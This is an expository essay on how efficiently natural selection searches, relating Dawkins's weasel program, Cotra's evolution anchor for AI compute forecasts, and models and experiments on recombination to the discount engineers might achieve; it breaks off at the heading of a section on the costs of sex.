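# How evolution improved its own search: recombination, modularity, the genetic code and the efficiency of natural selection

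## Natural selection as a search, and what an efficiency discount measures

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. Biologists and computer scientists often describe it as a search, meaning a procedure that tries many designs and keeps the ones that do better. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) take this literally and estimate how much computation the search used over billions of years to produce human intelligence. They treat the total as a guide to how much engineers might need, but usually expect engineers to need less because they should be able to search more efficiently than nature did. How much less is reasonable to expect depends partly on how inefficient natural selection was, which is a question about biology.

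An organism's genotype is its hereditary information, stored in DNA, a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit. Genes are the stretches of DNA that cells use to make proteins, and regulatory stretches control when and where they do so. The phenotype is the resulting body and behaviour. Copying DNA occasionally introduces errors, called mutations. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, cite an estimate of 100 to 200 new mutations in every human baby, of which about five fall in genes or regulatory regions. A population with a million births a year would then produce about five million such mutations annually, or about 250 for each of 20,000 genes. Wilf and Ewens roughly guess that one in 10,000 of these mutations is beneficial.

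Mutation is random in the sense that an organism's need for a change does not make that change more likely. Selection, which is not random, acts on phenotypes, because bodies live, die and breed, but only genotypes pass to the next generation. A genotype produces a phenotype through development, the growth of a body from a single cell. Dawkins (1986), in *The Blind Watchmaker*, compares genes to a recipe rather than a blueprint, because each gene influences local events among dividing cells and the overall shape emerges from all these events together. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that links each genotype to the phenotype it produces.

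Biologists picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype is a point, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness, meaning its reproductive success. Mutation scatters a population onto neighbouring points, and selection moves it uphill. On a peak, no single mutation improves fitness, so the population may have to cross a valley of less fit genotypes to reach a higher peak. On a plateau, most mutations make little difference. *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection* (Wagner, 2022) describes how a high, flat region can make a peak easier to reach. The picture is misleading in that a hillside has only a few directions, whereas a gene of 1,000 DNA units has 3,000 single-unit neighbours.

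### Random typing and cumulative selection

Dawkins's best-known illustration uses a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar allows 27 choices for each, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Blind random search draws complete strings until one matches, keeping nothing from the wrong ones, and needs about 10^40 draws on average. Dawkins estimated that his computer would have needed about 10^30 years to find the line this way.

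Cumulative selection retains improvements from one generation to the next. Dawkins's program started from a random string, copied it repeatedly with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled a target string and bred the next generation from it. Three runs reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Dawkins did not say how many copies the program made per generation, but with 100 (an arbitrary figure), each run would have tested between 4,100 and 6,400 strings.

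A simplified version shows where a figure of a few thousand comes from. Each trial copies the string once, changes one randomly chosen character to one of the 26 others, and keeps the copy only if it has more correct characters than its parent. When *d* characters are still wrong, the change falls on a wrong one with probability *d*/28 and then corrects it with probability 1/26, so the next improvement takes 728/*d* trials on average. A random string starts with about 27 characters wrong, so the expected total is 728/27 + 728/26 + ... + 728/1, or roughly 2,800 trials, a quarter of them spent on the last character. This is more than 36 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer trials than blind random search needs.

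Wilf and Ewens proved a general result for an even quicker scheme, in which a guesser fills in all the unsolved positions at random each round, learns which letters are right and keeps those. For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, the number of rounds grows roughly as K log L, whereas blind guessing needs K^L. Their formula gives about 104 rounds for Dawkins's phrase. They also applied it to a simplified genome in which all 20,000 genes need replacing and a better version of each has a one-in-40 chance of turning up per round, and got about 390 rounds. This refutes the objection that there are too many possible genomes for evolution to have had enough time. It doesn't estimate how long real evolution takes, because the model ignores the generations a favourable gene needs to spread and the many favourable genes lost by chance.

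The guesser needs 104 rounds rather than 2,800 trials because it works on every position at once and learns separately whether each letter is right, while the stripped-down program changes one character at a time. A living population comes close to this separate testing only if favourable mutations that arose in different individuals can end up in the same descendant, which requires recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different parents. So the model that Wilf and Ewens present as plain natural selection in effect includes recombination, one of the features that make evolution a better search.

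Blind random search cannot plausibly account for life. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed. Finding Dawkins's 28 characters at random would take about 10^40 tries, the top of that range. One of the four chains in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has 146 links with 20 options each, which makes about 10^190 possible chains. The search is easier than that number suggests, because many different sequences can do the same job. But even if one random sequence in a trillion worked, a body that needed four such proteins at once would turn up only once in 10^48 draws.

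### What the phrase leaves out

Dawkins acknowledged the main flaw in the example, which is that the program measures each string against a distant goal. Evolution has no goal, and natural selection depends only on whether an organism survives and reproduces now.

The second omission, epistasis, matters more for any estimate of efficiency. In real genomes the effect of a mutation often depends on which others are present, but in the program each correct letter earns the same credit whatever the other letters are, so the landscape is a single smooth hill. If the program gave credit only for complete words, it would have to find METHINKS by luck, at odds of one in 27^8, or about one in 280 billion, before selection had anything to keep from that word. How well cumulative selection works therefore depends on the landscape. The program is also free of noise, since the best copy always wins, whereas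 a well-adapted animal may drown before it breeds.

Finally, each letter in the phrase is both genotype and phenotype. Dawkins's next program separated the two, using nine numerical genes to control how branching figures called biomorphs grow. Each figure has 18 neighbours, because any gene can go up or down by one. Dawkins built left-right symmetry into the growth rule, partly to use fewer genes, so every mutation changes both sides of the figure together and no trials are wasted on lopsided figures. The programmer supplied this helpful bias, but in animals any bias with the same effect had to evolve.

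We can distinguish three kinds of search. Blind random search saves nothing between trials. Cumulative selection by mutation alone saves each improvement and makes small random changes to it, as the phrase program does. The third kind, which life on Earth uses, is cumulative selection with evolved aids. Sex brings good mutations together, and the genetic code reduces the harm from many errors. Genotype-phenotype maps leave many mutations harmless, modular organisation lets one part change without damaging another, and developmental toolkits put old genes to new uses.

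The vocabulary of the debate blurs these differences. Writers who call evolution "blind" usually mean that it has no foresight, which is true of all three. But a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists how human-designed systems compare with "just doing a random search" among the uncertainties of a well-known forecast. Taken literally, that is a comparison in which almost any engineer would do much better.

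### The computation behind the evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of 2020. It gives six estimates, each tied to a biological quantity. The largest, the evolution anchor, is based on the computation that all animal nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

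The first factor is time. Nervous systems probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or 10^16 seconds, when animals split from other complex life. The second is the amount of neural computation happening at any moment. Cotra took nematodes, which are tiny worms, as the typical case. About 10^21 are alive at once, give or take a factor of ten, and at roughly 10,000 FLOP per second each, they perform 10^25 FLOP per second in total. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform nearly as much, but humans have been numerous for only a tiny fraction of this period. Multiplying 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second gives 10^41 FLOP, which includes the computation of every worm, whether or not its lineage contributed to later evolution.

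Turning this total into a forecast requires assuming, as Cotra openly states, that our architectures and optimisation algorithms should be about as efficient as natural selection. She did not find this premise very convincing and gave the anchor a weight of 10%. She also named simple ways to improve on evolution. Natural populations are probably far larger than an efficient search needs, because the size of the ecological niche determines their size, and reproductive success is a noisy measure of any one ability.

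Still, she left the centre of the estimate at 10^41 FLOP, with a wide spread skewed toward smaller amounts, partly for simplicity. She also suspected that the estimate was too low, since simulating the DNA of early animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. And a large reduction would have put the anchor below her estimate for training a brain-sized neural network on tasks that take months or years, about 10^38 FLOP, which seemed odd for a hypothesis based on weaker optimisation methods. Leaving out the discount was therefore a modelling choice and doesn't show that evolution and engineers are equally efficient.

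Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier for rerunning evolution on a computer. They multiplied 10^19 insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second and a realistic electrical model about 1.2 million. Finer models need thousands of times more than the electrical model, and more abstract ones need hundreds of times less than the simple model. They estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS.

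These figures are in FLOPS, or operations per second, so they can't be compared directly with Cotra's total, which is in FLOP. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, they come to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's 10^41 falls near the bottom of that range. The low end is doubtful, because the inputs that Shulman and Bostrom list multiply out to about 10^34 FLOPS, a thousand times more than the 10^31 they print. Either way, they judged that brute force would remain out of reach even after another century of improvement in computer chips. Feasibility therefore depended on how much computation a more efficient search could save. They found no good basis for estimating the savings, which might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

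### What the discount compares

The efficiency discount is the computation that evolution took divided by the computation that an engineered search would take to reach the same result. If evolution took 10^41 FLOP and engineers could manage with 10^36, the discount is 10^5, or five orders of magnitude. Whether a discount is plausible depends on the total it applies to. Ten orders would reduce Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP to 10^31, and 25 orders would reduce it to 10^16, which by her figures is ten seconds of activity in one human brain. A discount of 25 orders makes sense, if at all, only when the starting total is far larger, as it is at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

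An efficiency discount also means little unless both searches produce the same result. Cotra points out that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. At her central rate, animal nervous systems together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so on the anchor's premise AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison is good evidence that engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution for a chosen skill. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaStar did not have to forage or grow a body.

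The denominator depends on the date, too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, traces its overly late dates mainly to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%. Five years at the higher rate multiply efficiency by about 240, against less than four at the lower. (The review gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own median is 10^41.)

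The numerator has a different weakness, because it measures the search effort behind a single success. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom consider the extreme case in which only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. The expected search effort would then be vastly greater than the total on Earth, and an engineer who only matched Earth's total would have no reason to expect the same result.

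Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in natural selection as a way of producing intelligence, and the saving comes from avoiding them. Some concern the goal, because selection rewards reproduction. Much of it goes into matters like the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, which an engineer can ignore. Better mutations would not make that contest relevant to intelligence. Other inefficiencies concern the variation available to selection. Nature keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes no use of statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. Biologists have an answer to these complaints about variation.

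### Evolvability

Evolution improved its own supply of variation. *How evolution learns to generalise* argues that earlier selection shaped the developmental processes that turn genotypes into phenotypes, so past evolution may have biased the variation available to later selection towards promising forms and away from useless ones. If that is right, natural selection already made some use of regularities in the effects of mutations, so an engineer has less to gain from using them.

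The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for evolution's search with all its aids in place, so this argument does not lower it. The argument does give us less reason to expect that engineers will improve on that figure by a huge factor, which is easy to expect if one imagines evolution as random typing.

Shulman and Bostrom note Baum's argument that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the organisation of the genome itself gives evolution a valuable representation to search with. Cotra's anchor counts only from the first neurons, when the genetic code and sex were already ancient, so it includes the benefit of these aids but leaves out the search that produced them. Engineers who start from scratch would have to supply their own equivalents, though they may be able to do so with little effort.

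Biologists discuss such aids under the name of evolvability. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, traced the word to the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who in 1931 listed it among nine characteristics of living things and meant little more than the ability to evolve. Later authors treated it as a matter of degree and disagreed about whether it belongs to organisms, populations or genomes. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* gives three of their definitions. For Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, evolvability is an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in phenotype, whether or not the variation is useful. David Houle ties it to the variation already present in a population, which governs how the population responds to selection in the short run. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg define it as the ability of a genome to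 produce adaptive variants. Andreas Wagner likewise requires the variation to be both heritable and adaptive.

These definitions can give different answers about the same organisms. A strain of bacteria with faulty DNA repair mutates more often, so it is more evolvable in Kirschner and Gerhart's sense even if nearly all the extra mutations are harmful. A population of identical clones has no evolvability in Houle's sense, yet it may later produce plenty of useful mutants. Measures of evolvability differ too. *The variability of evolvability*, published in 2025, assesses individuals by the range of phenotypes that random mutations of one genotype produce, and populations by how far fitness falls after the environment changes. Ogbunugafor (2023), in *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation*, names the concept's many interpretations as one of the main obstacles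 to its wider use.

For the efficiency discount, evolvability means the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. This includes variation that doesn't exist yet, because the search lasted hundreds of millions of years, but excludes harmful mutants, which add to the work of the search without advancing it. Dawkins asked whether evolvability can itself evolve. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts his suggestion that certain features act as watersheds, occasionally opening the way to a flood of later evolution. Such a feature can raise this capacity without being an adaptation for evolving, since it may have spread for another reason, such as helping its first owners survive.

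## Recombination: how mixing genomes speeds adaptation, and by how much

Recombination lets a population test many mutations separately, much as the guesser in Wilf and Ewens's model tests letters. In animals it happens through sexual reproduction. An animal inherits one set of chromosomes, the long DNA molecules that hold its genes, from each parent. When it makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes swap segments, and each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from every pair. Biologists call each swap a crossover, a position in the genome a locus, and the alternative versions of a gene alleles. This shuffling can combine two good alleles from different animals in one descendant, and it can separate a good allele from a bad one.

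### Competition between good mutations

Suppose a mutation with a 2% advantage appears in one member of an asexual population of a million. If it escapes accidental loss while it is rare, it needs about 690 generations to reach half the population. *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (Neher, Shraiman and Fisher, 2011) uses a standard formula in which the chance of escaping roughly equals the advantage itself. So if ten more mutations with the same advantage appear every generation, one escapes loss every five generations on average, and nearly 140 do so while the first is still spreading.

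Without recombination, lineages that carry different beneficial mutations compete with each other, which is called clonal interference. When one lineage wins, a beneficial mutation from a losing lineage disappears, and the winner can acquire it only if the same mutation happens again. The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller pointed out in the early 1930s that sex prevents much of this loss, because carriers of different mutations can mate and have offspring with both.

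Harmful mutations cause a similar problem. A new mutation with a 2% advantage may appear in a genome whose other mutations carry a 3% disadvantage, and if the lineage is asexual, it declines. If the advantage is larger than the disadvantage, the lineage spreads and the harmful mutations spread with it. Muller added that an asexual population can lose its least damaged genomes by chance and then has no easy way to rebuild them, a process now known as Muller's ratchet. A sexual population can rebuild them by combining undamaged parts of two genomes.

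In 1966, William Hill and Alan Robertson described how selection at one locus interferes with selection at neighbouring loci in a finite population. Selection quickly spreads genomes with good alleles at both loci and removes those with bad alleles at both, leaving many genomes that combine a good allele with a bad one. These differ little in fitness, so selection acts on them only weakly. Recombination breaks up these combinations, producing some offspring that are clearly fitter and others that are clearly less fit.

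It matters that the population is finite. *A mathematical analysis of the evolutionary benefits of sexual reproduction* (2015) includes a case where the population is infinite and the effects of different loci multiply. In that case, the sexual and asexual populations stay identical. Such a population already contains every combination of alleles in the proportions that shuffling would produce, so shuffling changes nothing. Real populations contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

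### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay estimated the size of the advantage in a 1999 paper and again in "Why have Sex?", a chapter of his 2003 textbook on information theory. In MacKay's model, a genome is a string of G bits. Each bit is good (1) or bad (0), and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. Every generation, N individuals produce 2N children, and the fitter half survive to become the next parents. The first genomes are random, so about half of their bits are good.

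If the children's fitness follows a bell curve, discarding the less fit half raises the average by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Progress per generation therefore depends on how widely the children differ in fitness.

With mutation alone, copying errors flip an average of *u* bits per child, which adds *u* to the variance in fitness (the square of its standard deviation) each generation. Keeping the top half removes a fraction 2/π of the variance, and the two effects balance when the variance is π*u*/2. Selection then raises average fitness by √*u* per generation. But once a fraction *f* of the bits is good, with *f* above one half, a random flip is more likely to hurt than help, and the flips lower average fitness by *u*(2*f* − 1). The net gain per generation is √*u* − *u*(2*f* − 1).

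Selection needs mutations to act on, but too many undo its gains. The best mutation rate *u* gives a net gain of 1/[4(2*f* − 1)] good bits per generation, which is half a bit when three quarters of the bits are good and a quarter of a bit near perfection. Even with the best rate throughout, the whole climb takes about G generations. Every bit starts random and ends settled, so the population acquires G bits of information in that time, which is where MacKay gets "roughly 1 bit per generation".

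With recombination and no mutation, each child takes every bit at random from one of its two parents. Two randomly chosen parents differ at about 2*f*(1 − *f*)G loci. The child has an even chance of getting the good bit at each of these loci, so each adds 1/4 to the variance, and siblings vary around their parents' average with variance *f*(1 − *f*)G/2. Differences between families add half of the variance that selection left among the parents. When the total variance is steady from one generation to the next, it equals *f*(1 − *f*)G/(1 + 2/π), and the gain per generation is about 0.62 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)G).

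At the start, with *f* at one half, that comes to 0.31√G. The square root appears for the same reason that the number of heads in G coin tosses typically differs from G/2 by roughly √G. Selection keeps the half of the genomes with the most heads, and recombination then tosses again wherever the parents differ.

If G = 10^8, roughly the size that MacKay's critic Robert Worden uses for the human genome, a population with recombination gains about 3,100 good bits in the first generation and reaches perfection in about 2.5√G, or 25,000, generations. With mutation alone, it needs about 100 million generations, or about 4,000 times as many.

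However, gaining one good bit doesn't always mean gaining one bit of information. A bit with a 60% chance of being right carries only about 0.03 bits of information, because reading it leaves the correct value very uncertain. After the first generation, each bit in the example has a 50.003% chance of being good, and the entire genome carries about 0.3 bits. The population acquires almost all of its information in later generations. Over the full climb it gains 10^8 bits in 25,000 generations, an average of 4,000 per generation, so the advantage remains under this stricter measure.

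The model makes several assumptions that favour recombination. The most important is that each bit adds the same amount to fitness, whatever the other bits are. The model also starts with both versions of every bit common in the population, so good mutations don't have to arise first. In people, two copies of the genome differ at only about one position in 1,000. If only 0.1% of the 10^8 loci vary, the initial gain falls from 3,100 bits per generation to about 100, and the useful variation runs out after about 800 generations unless mutation renews it.

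Selection in the model is perfectly accurate, whereas in nature many deaths are due to chance. If genetic differences account for 1% of the variation in survival, the gain falls to a tenth of its value in the model. The population must also be much larger than about 10,000, because a single good bit improves survival by only about one part in 8,000 in this example, and chance would outweigh so small an advantage in a smaller population.

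The model also assumes that each locus passes to the child independently, although real chromosomes pass on long stretches intact. The environment never changes, mates are always available, and sexual parents produce as many children as asexual ones. No harmful mutations arise in the version with recombination alone, and each individual has one copy of each gene, whereas most animals have two. MacKay relaxed some of these conditions, and according to Worden, versions with finite populations, uneven crossovers and some interaction between neighbouring loci still gained on the order of √G bits per generation.

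### Worden's speed limit

Worden published a much lower limit in 1995 and later defended it against MacKay in a postscript. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) measures what he calls genetic information in the phenotype. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species gains one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. If each mating pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, with or without sex. Four offspring therefore allow one bit and sixteen allow three. This limit applies to all the traits under selection combined.

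Worden applies the limit to brains by supposing that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains began to evolve, and that brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each. No animal brain could then contain more than about 10 million bits of evolved design. The rapid growth of the human brain took about two million years, under 1% of that history, so it could have added at most a few percent of the design. On this view, the human brain is mostly a larger version of a design that other primates already had.

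Worden argues in his postscript that MacKay's additive fitness is too unrealistic to apply to any living species, and doesn't try to reconcile the two results. A protein folds as a whole, so its usefulness is not a sum of points for each DNA unit. A chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions), and an eye or a brain works only if many details fit together. Worden argues that fitness is closer to a product of many factors, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

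Part of this objection doesn't apply to MacKay's model, which ranks the children and keeps the top half. The ranking is the same whether each good bit multiplies fitness by the same amount or adds the same amount, so replacing the sum with a product makes no difference if no factor is zero. Zeros do matter, because they mean that a change may be worthless until others are in place. Recombination can bring these changes together, but it can also separate them again before selection has had time to act.

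Worden's own example, which depends on the same point, is a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and improves fitness by 20%. Since almost no individual would have all 40 bits by luck, he divides the change into ten stages of four bits, with each stage improving fitness by 2%. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and their descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages, one after another, take about 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says he can think of no way for sex to make an established variant spread faster.

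A sexual population doesn't need to do that. If the ten stages are useful independently, it can spread all ten at once, and the total time falls to not much more than 130 generations. In an asexual population, carriers of different stages would compete. If each stage is useful only after the previous one, the stages must spread in order and sex saves much less time. The argument depends on how much of adaptation consists of independent improvements, which neither author measured.

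### A more general bound

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain why the older limits were so low. They define information by comparing the outcomes of evolution with and without selection. Selection adds two bits if it reliably determines which of the four DNA bases occupies a site, and a fraction of a bit if it only makes one base slightly more likely. They relate this information to the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. Killing half of each generation according to genotype has a cost of one bit.

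Hledík and colleagues note that earlier work limited the rate of gain to no more than the cost. They prove that the rate can be up to N times the cost in an asexual population of size N, and up to 2N times the cost in a sexual population when selection acts on both parents. Sex therefore at most doubles the upper limit, but sexual and asexual populations differ in how close they can get to it.

The information gained from a given amount of selection depends on how that selection is spread over generations. Suppose a good allele starts as a single copy among 100 individuals. If only its carrier breeds, the allele is certain to take over, but this takes 6.6 bits of selection and yields 6.6 bits of information, which is the old limit of one for one. Weak selection over many generations yields up to 100 bits for the same amount of selection that yields one bit under the old limit. Much of strong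 selection only makes the allele spread faster, which leaves no trace in the final genome. Kimura, who proposed a limit of this kind in 1961, and Worden both assumed deterministic evolution, where selection always has this low efficiency.

The same reasoning explains MacKay's square root. The amount of selection needed to favour an allele rises with the square of its advantage, while the resulting change in its frequency is proportional to the advantage. If recombination lets each locus respond separately, and selection favours alleles at G loci by 1/√G each, the total selection needed stays about the same however large G is, but the number of good alleles added grows as √G.

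Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 loci each, where every good allele gave a 1% advantage. Chance had so much influence in this tiny population that selection maintained only 0.088 bits of information per locus, or 88 bits in total, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. In larger simulations with 10,000 loci, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost than those with it.

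Their bound would in principle allow selection to specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations, at an average of 600 bits per generation. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection is strong and environmental changes may reverse earlier gains. But Worden's ceiling of 10 million bits for a brain depends on a limit of one bit per generation, so it can't be treated as a law if selection can exceed that limit.

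### Holding on to information against mutation

Selection also has to remove harmful mutations. In the post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, used this to estimate how much of the human genome could be meaningful. On average, each harmful mutation eventually causes one death or failure to reproduce. Yudkowsky argued that mammals can sustain about one bit of selection per generation and that copying errors change about one DNA unit in 10^8, so selection can protect only about 10^8 units. At two bits per unit, the meaningful part of the human genome would fit in 25 megabytes.

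Yudkowsky then tested the argument by simulating a sexual population, but didn't get the result he expected. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, rewrote the program and found that the supportable information varied as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate quadrupled the information, whereas Yudkowsky's argument predicted it would double. Another commenter ran the program without sex and got about 6, 12 and 27 bits at mutation rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, close to the inverse relationship Yudkowsky had expected.

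Wei Dai pointed out that there are a vast number of ways to choose which half of a population survives, so the choice can carry far more than one bit. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might extract that much from a deliberately chosen set of survivors, but that not all of it ends up in the gene pool. He was partly right, because recombination scrambles most of that information, but many small changes in allele frequency can still add up to more than one bit. Yudkowsky withdrew the figure of 25 megabytes but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a wiki entry about the debate, also concludes that evolution probably has some such limit but that this calculation may not be the right argument for it.

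MacKay's model had already predicted the inverse-square relationship, as a commenter called Jeff told Yudkowsky. The relationship arises because recombination gathers harmful mutations together. Some children inherit more of them than others, so a single death can remove many mutations. A population can tolerate about one error per genome per generation with mutation alone, and about √G with recombination.

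Watkins reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). In the paper's thought experiment, an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, wants to send Bob a message using only selective breeding. She breeds fruit flies in her cell for many generations and releases them, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The largest message she can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because each individual must carry the instructions for building a body.

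Watkins models the genome as L bits that mutate at rate *u*, with Alice breeding from the half of the population that best matches her chosen string. When mutation and selection balance, each bit of a long genome matches with a probability *p* only slightly above one half. The excess *p* − ½ is proportional to 1/(*u*√L), and the information per bit is proportional to the square of the excess, or 1/(*u*²L). Since the genome has L bits, the total information is proportional to 1/*u*² and doesn't depend on the genome's length. With an error rate of one in 1,000, Watkins's formula gives about 115,000 bits, while a short genome that selection keeps free of errors can hold only about 700.

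An asexual population of size N can hold only on the order of (log N)/*u* bits. To match a sexual population, its size would have to grow exponentially with 1/*u*, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates. Watkins's analysis assumes more thorough mixing than real sex provides, because a child can take each bit from a different member of the population. His simulations of ordinary two-parent sex, in populations of 500, gave a somewhat smaller capacity but still a large advantage over asexual breeding.

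These are upper limits. At an error rate of 10^-8, Watkins's formula would allow about 10^15 bits, far more than the human genome can store, so something else must limit how much information the genome holds. Watkins didn't know whether evolution tends to produce genomes that store information so diffusely, or whether such genomes would last.

### Linkage and the size of the population

Loci on the same chromosome are usually inherited together unless a crossover falls between them, a tendency called linkage. Because of linkage, selection acts less independently on each allele in real populations than in MacKay's and Watkins's models. Animals have many thousands of genes but typically only a few dozen crossovers per egg or sperm, so a new good mutation may stay linked to its neighbours for thousands of generations.

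Linkage also weakens the benefit of a larger population. In a small population, the rate of adaptation is the number of new beneficial mutations per generation, times the chance that each becomes established, times the size of its effect. Doubling the population doubles the number of mutations and so the rate. Neher and colleagues showed that when many mutations are spreading at once, the rate grows only as the logarithm of the supply of mutations. If a population already receives 1,000 beneficial mutations per generation, making it 1,000 times larger only about doubles the speed of adaptation. More frequent recombination helps much more, since in their models the rate of adaptation rises with the square of the recombination rate.

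Daniel Weissman and Nick Barton found a related ceiling in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012). They modelled loci along a chromosome with crossovers scattered between them, and calculated how often new beneficial mutations spread through the whole population. If the rate without interference would be Λ₀ and the genome has R crossovers per generation, the actual rate is about Λ₀/(1 + 2Λ₀/R). Interference barely lowers the rate when beneficial mutations are rare, but when they are very common the rate levels off near R/2, although it rose slightly above that in simulations.

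Human genomes have about 35 crossovers per generation, so the ceiling would be near 17 or 18 completed mutations per generation. MacKay's population with G = 10^8 completes about 4,000 per generation, since all 10^8 good alleles finish spreading within 25,000 generations. The comparison is unfair to MacKay in one respect, because his good alleles start out common, while Weissman and Barton's start as single copies. Still, the gap suggests that much of the speed-up from sex in MacKay's model may depend on loci that recombine freely.

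Plant and animal breeders usually work with existing variation and often get steady improvement for many generations. Their standard theory, the infinitesimal model, explains this by assuming that a trait depends on infinitely many genes with tiny effects. *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* (2024) notes that the model also requires an infinite population. If either the number of genes or the population is finite, the gain per generation eventually falls towards zero. Recombination rearranges existing variation, so in the long run only mutation can replace what selection and chance remove.

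The evolution anchor counts the neural activity of about 10^21 nematodes. If those worms formed populations large enough for interference to dominate, most of them would have added to the total neural activity but hardly sped up the search.

### Experiments with and without sex

Experimenters can test these ideas in microbes by switching recombination on and off. Matthew Goddard, Charles Godfray and Austin Burt did so with yeast in *Sex increases the efficacy of natural selection in experimental yeast populations* (2005). They deleted two genes to make a strain that went through the steps of sex without mixing its genes, and compared it with a normal strain over about 300 generations. In a mild environment they found no difference. In a harsh one, with high temperature and salt, the sexual strain's growth rate rose by about 94% and the asexual strain's by about 80%.

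Tim Cooper tested clonal interference more directly in *Recombination speeds adaptation by reducing competition between beneficial mutations in populations of Escherichia coli* (2007). *E. coli* normally reproduces by dividing, but some cells carry a loop of DNA called the F plasmid, which lets one cell pass genes to another. Cooper followed populations with and without recombination at low and high mutation rates. If recombination works by reducing competition between beneficial mutations, it should help most when there are many of them. It increased the rate of adaptation about three times as much at the high mutation rate as at the low one. One beneficial mutation that appeared in six of the populations also took longer to spread without recombination.

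Sequencing whole populations later let researchers track individual mutations. In *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution* (2016), Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai evolved yeast for about 1,000 generations, with a round of sex every 90 generations in some populations and none in others. The sexual populations adapted faster. In the asexual ones, groups of mutations rose and fell in frequency together, and clearly harmful mutations spread to every cell because they were attached to good ones. Recombination prevented this by letting selection act on mutations more nearly one by one.

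Other experiments help separate the two benefits of sex. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, varied the mutation rate and environment of yeast over 300 generations with 11 rounds of sex. They attribute the advantage of sex to separating good mutations from bad. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* (2017) reports that in rotifers, which are microscopic aquatic animals, the early benefit came instead from combining good alleles. The researchers mixed rotifers adapted to scarce food with others adapted to salty water, and put them in an environment with both problems. They suggest that clearing out harmful mutations may become more important later, when a population has less left to gain.

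MacKay's assumption that good alleles are already common also fits some experiments better than others. Many laboratory populations begin as identical clones, so they can adapt only once mutations arise. *Embracing Complexity* (2023), a review of yeast experiments that start with high genetic variation, concludes that this variation, rather than new mutations, drives most of the early adaptation, and that sex makes adaptation more efficient.

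None of these experiments showed anything near a thousandfold advantage, but we shouldn't expect one over a few hundred generations, with only a handful of important mutations to combine. The yeast also mated only once every few dozen generations. The experiments are strong evidence that clonal interference and harmful passengers slow asexual adaptation, but we can't infer from them how much slower animals would have evolved without sex over hundreds of millions of years.

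### What sex costs

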